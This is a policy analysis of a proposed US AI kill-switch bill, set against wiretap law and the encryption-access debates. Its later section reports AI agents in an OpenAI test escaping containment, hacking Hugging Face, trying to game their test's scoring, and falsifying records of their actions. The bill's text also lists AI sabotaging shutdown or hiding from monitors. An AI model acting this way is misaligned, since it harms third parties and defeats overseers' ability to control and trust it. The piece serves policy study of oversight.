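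The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would require companies to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut [AI systems] down". Throttling, or slowing a system, is part of a graduated scheme that CISA must consider when it writes the rules, not one of the four mandatory capabilities. Under that scheme, a company facing a credible risk could slow the model's responses, reduce its computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

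#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four types:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
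- the system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires actual harm. The bill's examples of a system escaping control include changing its safety restrictions and gaining access to its trained parameters without permission, but the general definition could cover fairly minor misbehaviour. The main restraint is that the action ordered must be proportionate to the incident.

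A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Yet the bill requires companies to build in a way to shut a system down, but not a way to monitor it. A company that monitors its models closely will find and have to report more incidents of concealment than one that does little monitoring.

All four types exclude events during structured testing, including "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the Commerce Department's use of export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 and to a breach in July, when an AI agent broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others.

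The bill might still have applied to part of that case. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the agent combined the unreleased model with one of OpenAI's GPT models. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode arose from structured testing, and the bill's wording does not settle the question.

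#### From order to appeal

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order can require any of the four actions. The company must carry it out. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve the model's trained parameters and operating data, notify users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection, and the Secretary reports the incident and the order to Congress.

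The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request counts as refused if no decision comes. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for the outcome.

The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, and it leaves in place the court's ordinary power to suspend an agency's order while it considers a case. Only the company has these rights; a hospital that depended on the model would be entitled to notice where practicable, but the bill gives it no way to appeal. The bill also sets no expiration date for an order and no procedure for bringing a model back into service.

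#### Penalties

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the law, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the emergency provisions, for instance by defying an order. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would owe that amount after 25 days. The Secretary must consider how serious the violation was and whether the company acted in good faith. A minor violation or technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The Secretary can also issue subpoenas and ask the Attorney General to take a company to court.

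### How the bill compares with CALEA

| Provision | CALEA | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Telephone carriers and, since 2005, broadband providers | Commercial AI operators above the cost and revenue thresholds |
| Required capability | Isolate and deliver a target's communications | Stop inference, end access, suspend accounts, shut down |
| Technical standards | Industry writes them; anyone can ask the FCC to fill gaps | CISA writes binding rules and publishes voluntary standards |
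| Limits on official design demands | Police cannot dictate a design or block a new service | None |
| Timetable | Four years to comply, later extended | Rules due within 90 days; no separate period for building |
| Authority for each use | Court order or other lawful authorisation | Determination by the Secretary |
| Who carries it out | An employee or officer of the carrier | The company; the bill names no role |
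| Notice to those affected | None; the tap must be unobtrusive | Notice to users as far as practicable |
| Record of each use | Signed record kept by the carrier | Company's confirmation, CISA's check, report to Congress |
| Cost | Up to $500 million in public money, mainly for older equipment | No public money |
| Security of the mechanism | Duty on the carrier under section 105 | No specific duty |
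| Highest penalty | $10,000 a day, imposed by a judge | $20 million a day, imposed by the Secretary |

The bill differs most from CALEA in its timetable. It would give CISA 90 days to write binding rules, whereas the industry standard under CALEA took years. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a system would not be due until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to meet the binding rules before seeing the voluntary standards.

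Ninety days is very short, though the engineering is probably easier in one respect. The bill would cover a handful of companies rather than well over a thousand carriers, and a developer that runs its own service can already refuse requests and withdraw a model. It is harder to stop part of a service without disrupting whatever depends on it, and CISA would have to decide how much of that ability to require.

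The bill would also let the Secretary order a shutdown first and defend it in court afterwards, whereas a judge must approve a wiretap for content before it starts. The people affected by a shutdown would at least know about it and could complain publicly, which a person whose phone is tapped usually can't do. The reports to Congress would add some outside scrutiny, but the bill gives no deadline for them and exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

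### No duty to secure the switch

The version of the AI Kill Switch Act that Lieu's office published has no equivalent of CALEA's section 105, which controls who can activate a tap. The bill requires a company to have the four capabilities and obey orders, but it has no rules on who inside the company may trigger a shutdown, how to verify that an order came from the Secretary, or how to keep intruders away from the controls. The duty to preserve operating data applies only after an order, so the company would not have to keep an audit log of every use of the shutdown mechanism.

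The bill's list of incidents has the same gap. It covers interference with a lawful shutdown, but probably not an intruder or a dishonest employee using the mechanism to shut down a working model, because that would involve neither a lawful instruction nor misbehaviour by the AI system. The company might have no duty under the bill to report such a shutdown, even if thousands of businesses lost the service. Misuse of the power to suspend individual accounts could be harder to notice, since it might affect only one customer.

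Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access and misuse. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. These general duties don't single out shutdown controls but could plausibly cover them. The federal bill has no such duty.

CISA might fill some of the gap. It could recommend access controls and logging in its voluntary standards. It might also argue that a company has not "maintained" a shutdown capability if an intruder could easily disable it. That reading would support binding rules to keep the switch working, but it would offer less support for requiring safeguards against unauthorized use of a working switch.

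## The case against mandated access: it weakens security and invites surveillance

A law can require a company to secure its wiretap equipment or shutdown controls, but security researchers such as Matt Blaze, Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Bruce Schneier have argued since the early 1990s that nobody can reliably secure access built in on government orders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), all American civil-liberties groups, make a related case and also argue that surveillance does harm even when no intruder gets in. Many of these arguments come from disputes over encryption, so some don't apply to an AI service that can already read its users' prompts.

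### The Clipper Chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls between two telephones. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative chip, called Clipper, with strong encryption that the government could undo. AT&T switched to Clipper, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

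The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993 as "a voluntary program", according to USACM (1994), the policy committee of an American computing society. Clipper was therefore not mandated, but the government could use export controls to press companies to adopt it. Companies could export products with Clipper freely but needed an arms-control licence to export other encryption products.

The scheme relied on "key escrow", in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold half of the government's copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent the call's temporary key in a form that only the chip's own key could unlock. Police with legal authority could record the call, obtain both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the recording.

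In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that a user could keep the strong encryption while making the government's access useless. That June, NIST, the federal standards agency, pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that this did not expose anyone's calls. NIST added that the method was too slow to be much use for live calls, and that anyone avoiding the police would probably just use a different device. It also said the designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature.

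NIST was right about what Blaze had found, so Clipper is weak evidence that built-in access lets intruders in. It is better evidence that such access is hard to design, because even the NSA's version did not reliably give police what they wanted. In its last point, NIST also conceded one of the critics' first objections, that criminals had no reason to use a product the government had said it could decrypt.

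Clipper lasted until 1996, according to MacSurfer's *Remember the Clipper chip?*. The government tried other forms of key escrow and gave up by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks the idea would have failed even with a sounder chip, because the key database would have attracted spies and because Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free.

### Keys Under Doormats

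The dispute returned in 2014, when Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default. FBI Director James Comey asked for a "front door" governed by court orders, and said designing access in from the start was safer than improvising it later. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, Bellovin, Landau and Schneier, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), which asked whether companies could give police such "exceptional access" without unacceptable risk.

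They worked through two cases. For a messaging app, the natural approach is to lock each message's key a second time, so that an escrow holder can open it too. This conflicts with two practices that had made messaging safer:

- **Forward secrecy:** the app deletes each temporary key after use, so someone who breaks in later can't read old messages. An escrow key that opens old messages brings the danger back.
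- **Authenticated encryption:** one key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it. Anyone who receives that key to read messages can also forge them.

The maker of a locked phone would have to verify requests from thousands of police agencies around the world and protect, for years, keys that could open its customers' devices.

The paper likens guaranteed access to a rule that every aircraft must be controllable from the ground, which would help in a hijacking but would be enormously difficult, costly and risky. The paper had no detailed proposal to examine, so it inferred what police wanted from speeches and existing practice. Its conclusion is therefore an expert judgement about likely designs, and it asks the police to publish a specification that others could test.

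Critics of mandated access also doubted that it was needed. In 1992, an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, but this did not happen. Bankston (2015), testifying to Congress for the think-tank programme New America's Open Technology Institute, said that police encountered encryption in only 41 of 3,576 wiretaps in 2013 and still obtained readable text in 32 of those 41. But such figures leave out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected them to fail. CALEA's auditors also heard of police doing this.

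### Telling a lawful user from an intruder

A switch copies a call for anyone who can give it a valid command. It can check a password but not whether the person using it has a genuine court order. Schneier (2024) writes in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* that the technology "cannot differentiate between good guys and bad guys".

Employees may also misuse wiretap access. Abelson and colleagues report that insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including political leaders, judges and journalists.

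The same is true of any powerful control, including those companies use to run their own networks. Banks keep administrators despite the risk of theft, and they limit what each one can do. A second approval and an audit log can likewise make wiretap misuse harder to commit and easier to detect. EPIC (2025) partly accepts this approach. It blames CALEA's wiretap systems for the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American carriers, which is disputed, but it supported an FCC ruling that carriers must secure those systems.

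Schneier's point is strongest when only the users can read a message, because a mandate then creates a way for outsiders to read it. An AI developer that stores conversations already has such an access point to protect.

### More features, more flaws

Blaze (2016) told a House subcommittee that doubling the size of software generally makes it far more than twice as vulnerable, because each new feature can interact with all the others. Bankston quotes Bellovin as writing that the code for a back door "is itself a danger". If a bug in that code gives control of the whole system, an intruder may not need to imitate the police.

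Blaze also argued that access features are likely to be poorly built, because customers gain nothing from them and developers short of time and money will spend as little on them as the law allows. Such a feature may work well enough for the police while containing a large share of the system's exploitable defects.

Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA tested telephone switches built to meet government wiretap requirements, it found security problems in every one submitted. They do not compare these with switches that lacked the wiretap feature, so the result doesn't show how many of the problems the requirement caused.

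The security risk depends heavily on how many companies a mandate covers. Abelson and colleagues feared a rule that would reach hundreds of thousands of app developers. They acknowledged that telephone and internet carriers use more uniform technology and are more likely to have the resources to manage flaws. A law for a handful of large AI companies would be closer to the carriers' situation. The risk also depends on how much new code the mandate requires, and keeping billing records for longer takes very little compared with giving police a live feed of conversations.

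### One place to attack

Someone has to hold the keys or passwords to an access system, and anyone who steals them gains the same access as the police. Engineers would normally keep such credentials offline or split them among several people. Abelson and colleagues argue that police demands for fast access make both precautions impractical.

Blaze saw no good choice of who should keep the keys. A central agency would be a very attractive target, but if each company kept its own keys, some would lack the resources to protect them. Whoever kept the keys would also have to recognise genuine requests from thousands of American police agencies, sometimes in an emergency, and would inevitably release the wrong keys from time to time.

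The danger does not depend on encryption, because a list of people under surveillance is valuable to a spy even if it contains no messages. Abelson and colleagues cite a break-in at Google in which Chinese agents got into a database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out whom American investigators were watching.

Large stores of personal data exist even without a mandate, and Blaze recommended that police use them. He told Congress that investigators could often get evidence from cloud companies through ordinary legal process, which made built-in access less necessary. By that reasoning, police could serve a court order for chat logs that an AI developer already keeps. *Keys Under Doormats* objects to a different arrangement, in which police get rapid, automated access to a company's readable data. A law that made the developer keep logs it would otherwise delete falls between the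 two. It might not create a new way into the system, but an attacker who got in would get more data.

*Chinese Hackers Used U.S. Government-Mandated Wiretap Systems* (Tuccille, 2024) recounts that in 2019 a Carnegie Endowment working group was willing to discuss police access to data stored on mobile phones but warned that access to data in transit would create "a massive target". Chat logs are also stored data, but a developer may keep millions of people's conversations together, which makes them a much larger target than one phone.

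### Limits that may not last

Civil-liberties groups also expect governments to find new uses for whatever a company can collect. EFF's *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance* (December 2025) argues that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, police and private litigants will eventually ask for it.

Its main example is the "reverse" warrant. Unlike an ordinary warrant, which starts with a suspect, a reverse warrant makes a company search all its users' records for anyone who was near a certain place or typed a certain phrase. Companies had collected these records for their own purposes, and police later found a way to search them in bulk.

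This prediction about politics and law doesn't always come true. EFF itself reports that courts are beginning to find such broad demands unconstitutional, and that Google has made it difficult or impossible for itself to supply mass location data. Widening a power also isn't necessarily an abuse. CALEA's extension to broadband followed a change in how people communicated. Abelson and colleagues ask what expiry date a law on exceptional access would have, which suggests one safeguard. If the law expired, lawmakers would have to defend the power again to keep it.

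### Speaking less freely

Bankston told Congress that people who think they may be under surveillance communicate less freely. This "chilling effect" can occur even if no one breaks into the system or misuses it. EFF applies the same reasoning to chatbots, with examples such as a person asking how to escape an abusive relationship.

Neither measures the effect, and people's behaviour complicates the claim. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports that people reveal much more to chatbots than they did to search engines, even though employers, lawyers and government agencies may be able to obtain the conversations. Perhaps the risk doesn't deter them, or they don't know about it. A well-publicised law requiring companies to keep every conversation could have a stronger effect than a retention policy that few customers read.

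Excluding content from monitoring might not remove the fear of surveillance. Bankston quotes Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who said that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". A record of repeated calls to a clinic can reveal an illness, although the number of chips a company rented last month reveals much less about any individual.

### When other governments ask

In 2015 American officials objected to a law China was considering that would have made technology companies hand over encryption keys. Bankston asked how they could credibly object if the United States imposed a similar requirement. A U.S. requirement would also leave companies unable to tell a foreign government that they had no means of complying.

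Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, they asked, must the company give the Chinese police access? Someone would have to decide which countries respected the rule of law enough to take part, and excluded governments could still threaten a company's local business.

China, India and the United Arab Emirates, Bankston's own examples, all pressed companies for access even though the United States had no law requiring it for encrypted data. Without such a law, the United States could still object to these demands, and some companies could truthfully say they were unable to comply. An AI developer that stores conversations in readable form cannot truthfully say that, whatever American law requires.

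### Which arguments depend on encryption

The argument that mandated access conflicts with forward secrecy and authenticated encryption applies only to encrypted content. The other arguments also apply to content that a company can read and, to varying degrees, to metadata.

| Argument | Readable content | Metadata records |
|---|---|---|
| Access undoes newer encryption practices | Does not apply | Does not apply |
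| The system can't recognise a lawful user | Applies | Applies |
| Added complexity adds flaws | Depends on how much the company must build | Weak if the company already keeps the records |
| One access point concentrates risk | Strong for large stores of conversations | Strong for target lists, weaker for billing totals |
| The capability outlives its limits | Applies | Applies; location records are an example |
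| People speak less freely | Strong | Depends on what the records reveal about a person |
| Other governments make the same demand | Applies | Applies |

### What the groups say about AI conversations

Of the four groups, EFF has made the most direct statement about chat logs. Its December 2025 article says that the US Constitution already requires police to get a warrant for them, as for e-mail, by showing probable cause and describing specifically what they want. It asks AI companies to reduce the data that police can reach and to make three promises:

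- to fight bulk demands in court
- to warn users before complying with a legal demand, so that they can contest it
- to publish regular counts of the demands they receive

Elsewhere, EFF calls for state and federal laws to minimise the personal data that companies collect, keep and disclose. It says that AI built into a device's system should have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. It also asks messaging apps to prevent AI features from leaking these conversations automatically, and to give users an accessible way to turn off AI access. EFF accepts targeted access with a warrant, but a duty to retain every conversation would conflict with its aim of reducing the data companies keep.

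The other groups' recent statements mostly concern how the government uses AI. In March 2026, ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War over limits on government use of its models. Their court filing warned that using AI tools on the government's immense collections of data could invade privacy, chill speech and make discriminatory profiling easier. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, written for EPIC, Scott (2026) argued that Congress should stop agencies from using AI on Americans' information bought from data brokers or gathered without a warrant through foreign surveillance. These arguments would matter if an agency obtained chat logs in bulk, but neither is a position on whether AI companies should keep those logs.

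The Star reports that OpenAI's automated system flagged ChatGPT messages from the attacker in a British Columbia mass shooting months before the attack. Staff reviewed the messages and banned the account, but did not tell the police because they found no evidence of imminent planning. OpenAI was already monitoring conversations without a legal mandate, so the dispute was about when it should have reported what it found.

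Jennifer Granick, an ACLU surveillance lawyer, predicted more lawsuits over when AI companies must report users to the police. Greg Nojeim, who directs CDT's work on surveillance, called this "not an easy task" for AI providers in a remark that CDT shared in February 2026. In these comments, neither of them opposed monitoring or endorsed a duty to report.

### How others have extended the argument

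Legal scholar Paul Ohm argues that American law on stored communications probably doesn't authorise reverse searches, and that they probably also violate the Constitution, according to Stanford CIS (2026), a law and technology centre. He expects the practice to spread to chatbots, where police could ask for the identity of everyone who had typed a particular prompt.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, a case about location records. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that the decision undercuts the government's claim that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. The ruling doesn't mention AI, so this is the two lawyers' inference.

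The largest known demand for chat logs came from a private litigant, the *New York Times*, in a copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to preserve a vast number of users' logs, as Common Dreams recounts. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that nearly all of them belonged to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He argues that the police, a government agency or a hacker could also obtain the same stored conversations.

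Christakis sees a partial answer in a WhatsApp mode that Meta launched in May 2026. The mode uses a form of confidential computing to keep Meta from reading users' conversations with its chatbot, which makes it hard for Meta to hand them over or lose them in a breach. Christakis acknowledges that it also keeps Meta from noticing a user who is planning an attack. A law that required readable logs of every AI conversation would presumably force Meta to change or withdraw this mode, and the objections to weakening encryption would then apply to chatbots too.

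## The case for mandated capability: authorities must be able to act when it matters

A company that can't read its customers' conversations can't hand them to a detective with a warrant either. Officials who want access built in beforehand start from that loss. Their argument has four steps:

1. The law already lets the authorities act, usually with a judge's approval.
2. New technology can make that power useless, even though no legislature voted to remove it.
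3. Engineers can't add the missing capability in the middle of an emergency.
4. Without a regulated mechanism, officials will improvise, and improvised methods are more dangerous and harder to oversee.

The FBI made this argument about telephones in 1994. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act now make a similar argument about AI, although its first step is harder for them to support.

### The FBI's warning in 1994

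*Wiretapping and the Digital Telephony Bill* (Cohen, 1994) recounts that on 18 March 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that the country faced "a grave and growing problem". Freeh said that electronic surveillance had helped convict more than 22,000 dangerous felons in a decade, and that new telephone technology was now obstructing it. He insisted he wanted no new authority, only to keep the existing balance. "We could be out of the wiretap business in a very short time," he added, according to a Reuters report that Ferguson (1994) reposted.

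Freeh's evidence was less dramatic. When Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether digital telephony had ever made a wiretap order impossible to carry out, Freeh replied, "We've had problems just short of that," and cited the 91 cases from the FBI's survey. *EPIC Seeks Release of FBI Wiretap Data* (1994) reproduces the transcript. Two months later he told *Newsday* that agencies had been unable to execute about 81 orders. Cohen also quotes an EFF account of internal FBI documents, released after a lawsuit, in which field offices reported no difficulty with wiretaps.

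Others confirmed part of the problem, and their accounts are good evidence that it was growing but poor evidence of a crisis. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) records that GAO analysts found real obstacles to tapping several newer services. Roy Neel, who led the telephone companies' association, knew of only "a handful" of difficulties in March. By August he agreed that police would probably lose much of their ability to wiretap "in a number of cases with new enhanced services". Yet EFF's *House Telecommunications Subcommittee Considers Digital Telephony Proposal* (1994) reports that in September he still questioned whether the FBI had proved its case.

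The House committee had a stronger argument for acting early. When one monopoly ran the local network, police could settle each technical problem with that company. After the Bell system broke up and new services spread, police had to deal with many companies. The FBI and the telephone companies formed a committee to find solutions, but membership was voluntary and nobody could enforce its recommendations.

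The committee also noted that private deals between police and a telephone company escaped public and legislative scrutiny. A statute gave Congress a chance to set limits. The same law, for example, required investigators to get a court order, rather than just a subpoena, for records of whom a person e-mailed.

The FBI also argued that acting early would be cheap, because companies would plan for wiretaps at the design stage and spread the cost across the industry. Carriers answered that nobody could price a feature for technology that didn't exist yet. CALEA's later history gives the FBI's argument some support. By the FBI's own estimate, carriers activated the wiretap software on a much larger share of their newer wireless switches than of their older ones.

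### From switches to encryption

CALEA left customers free to use encryption that their carrier couldn't undo. In July 1996 Freeh urged the Senate Commerce Committee to adopt universal key escrow, according to testimony circulated in *Freeh Testimony 7/25/96* (Banisar, 1996). A year later he told senators that "virtually uncrackable encryption" was among the hardest problems facing law enforcement, in a statement reposted in *the "remarkable" testimony of Freeh* (Farber, 1997).

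Two decades later, the FBI was making much the same request. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, called for devices that "both provide data security and permit lawful access", as quoted in Techdirt's *White Paper Points Out Just How Irresponsible 'Responsible Encryption' Is* (2018). But the bureau had become reluctant to say how such devices should work. At a National Academies workshop, the FBI's James Baker said it did not intend to impose any particular solution. This moderate-sounding position left security researchers with no design to test.

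### Six principles from GCHQ

Two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, offered more detail in November 2018. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, proposed six principles for access to encrypted services and devices:

- **Need and authority:** officials seek access only for a legitimate need, with legal authorisation, and when it is the least intrusive option.
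- **Adaptation:** investigators keep up with technology, and companies don't knowingly remove useful access when customers gain nothing from the change.
- **Incomplete access:** officials accept that they will sometimes fail to get in.
- **Targeting:** governments get no unfettered access, and a person at the company takes part in every request.
- **Trust:** the mechanism does not fundamentally change the relationship between a company and its users.
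- **Transparency:** outside experts can examine the design, and the public can learn how widely officials use it.

Levy and Robinson called a global escrow system under government control "catastrophically dumb", a sharp break from what Freeh had wanted. Their requirement that a person at the company act on each request resembles CALEA's rule that a carrier's employee must activate each tap. It also means an agency can't quietly monitor millions of people.

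Levy and Robinson gave the example of a group chat, where the messaging company usually controls which devices belong to the conversation. With a valid order, the company could add the police as an extra participant and suppress the notification that would normally appear. The messages would stay encrypted between all the devices, including the police's. Levy and Robinson considered this no more intrusive than a traditional wiretap.

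This design needs no master key, so it avoids some of the objections in *Keys Under Doormats*. But the app would have to mislead users about who was in the conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the principle on trust. An intruder who gained control of the function could also join conversations unseen. Levy and Robinson answer that a company can already harm its users in many ways, and that an acceptable mechanism must not make it easier for an attacker to do so. In a reply for Lawfare, Susan Landau, one of the fifteen signatories of *Keys Under Doormats*, called their article "something different" from the usual arguments.

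They also explained why they didn't want police to rely on hacking suspects' phones instead. Hacking requires a government to keep a stock of software flaws that it hasn't reported to the manufacturer, and criminals may find the same flaws. Government demand could also encourage a market in these flaws that is open to any buyer with enough money. Critics can fairly reply that the flaws exist anyway, whereas a mandate might create new ones. The comparison still matters, because refusing a mandate doesn't stop police from looking for a way in.

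### The sponsors' case for an AI kill switch

When Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July 2026, Lieu's office pointed out that no rule required developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. In an interview summarised in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu compared the bill to car crash testing. He said companies could build their models as they liked, but someone had to be able to stop a finished model that turned out to have a catastrophic flaw. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, compared it to brakes. He expected customers to trust AI with riskier work if its developer could shut it down.

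Lieu can't argue, as Freeh could, that he is asking for no new authority, because the bill would create the government's power to order a shutdown as well as the capability to carry one out. His best alternative is to argue that the government already intervenes, using laws written for other purposes.

That happened in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. A purpose-built procedure ought to prevent this kind of accident, in which an order aimed at some users shuts out all of them.

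The bill might not have prevented it, though. Lieu's office described the danger as the models' advanced hacking ability, but ability alone is not an incident that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give an order. Anthropic also had no trouble stopping the models, but it needed a way to tell which customers the order covered. A know-your-customer rule would address that need more directly than a kill switch.

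### The break-in at Hugging Face

The sponsors' other example was an attack by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many found a way to communicate, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

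OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some had also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

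These findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that they had disclosed any other removals important to their conclusions.

The dates matter more than the agents' methods for judging whether a government order could have helped. They come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

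| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unexpected activity in an earlier test; on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
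| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

### Would a shutdown order have helped?

The Secretary's power to send OpenAI an order would almost certainly not have helped at Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and until then the Secretary would have had no reason to send one. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it began stopping the tests on its own initiative.

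The better opportunity came on 27 June, when staff saw warning signs and could have ended the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It had the means to stop the agents, but its monitoring and judgement failed. Moran has introduced a separate bill that would make developers report serious incidents within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a reposted opinion piece. Developers would still have to notice an incident before they could report it.

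Tom's Hardware noted that the kill switch bill's exclusion for structured testing might have prevented an order even if OpenAI had noticed sooner. The bill was not a response to this case. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the published draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

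Some exclusion for tests makes sense, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and shouldn't have to report it as an emergency every time they succeed. Congress could end the exclusion when a test affects someone else's computers. As written, the bill focuses on models in commercial service, where companies often have more safeguards running. OpenAI says the protections it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe, but it had turned some of them off for the test.

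The bill's supporters can point out that OpenAI took days to shut down the research model and closely related models, even though it wanted to. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, then found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company that had to maintain and rehearse a full shutdown procedure might have known where every copy was running.

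### Making an existing power reliable

Supporters have a good answer to the wiretap comparison. CALEA made carriers add a function many of their switches lacked, and Levy and Robinson's proposal would make a messaging company change how its app behaves. But an AI company that runs its own service can already read requests, refuse them, suspend customers and withdraw a model. Anthropic used that power in June and OpenAI used it in July. A mandate to stop a model would therefore add little new access and would mostly require the company to keep its existing controls working, even when a shutdown would cost it money.

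Such a mandate also does well on Levy and Robinson's principle about trust, which they explain as not asking a company to do something fundamentally different from its normal business. The mandate requires no one to deceive users or send their conversations outside the company.

The answer doesn't justify every oversight mechanism. A duty to store all conversations, or to give an agency a live feed of them, could require a company to build something it doesn't have. The answer also doesn't work for an open-weight model running on somebody else's computers, and Lieu accepts that his bill would not affect such models.

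### The critics' reply

A commentary in CyberScoop compares the AI Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip and warns that Congress would be ordering American companies to ship agents "weak-by-design". The flaw Blaze found in Clipper in 1994 let users evade the government's access, but the commentary describes it as letting outsiders exploit that access. The commentary concedes that the analogy has limits, since Clipper endangered the secrecy of messages and a shutdown mechanism creates a different risk.

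The critics have a stronger argument about who could give the command. A company's own staff operate its existing controls. To obey the government quickly, the company would also need a way to receive orders from outside and check that they were genuine, and an impostor might get past that check. This part may well be new. The risk would be smaller if an employee had to confirm each order by another route, and much larger if officials could operate the switch directly. The bill neither requires nor rules out a direct connection.

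The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. It traces the bill to science-fiction scenarios, such as an AI that changes the passwords on its servers and locks out its operators. A switch that depended on those servers might then be useless, so a serious requirement would have to include a way to stop the machines from outside.

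Critics can also use the supporters' best argument against them, since a law may not be necessary if companies can already stop their models. EFF's Jerry Berman made a similar argument in 1994, when he told Congress that carriers were solving the FBI's problems through cooperation. The House committee answered that voluntary cooperation couldn't keep up with so many companies and services. That answer is weaker for a handful of AI developers, because officials can call each one. It becomes somewhat stronger if a developer refuses to cooperate, or if officials and companies reach private understandings that nobody else can examine.

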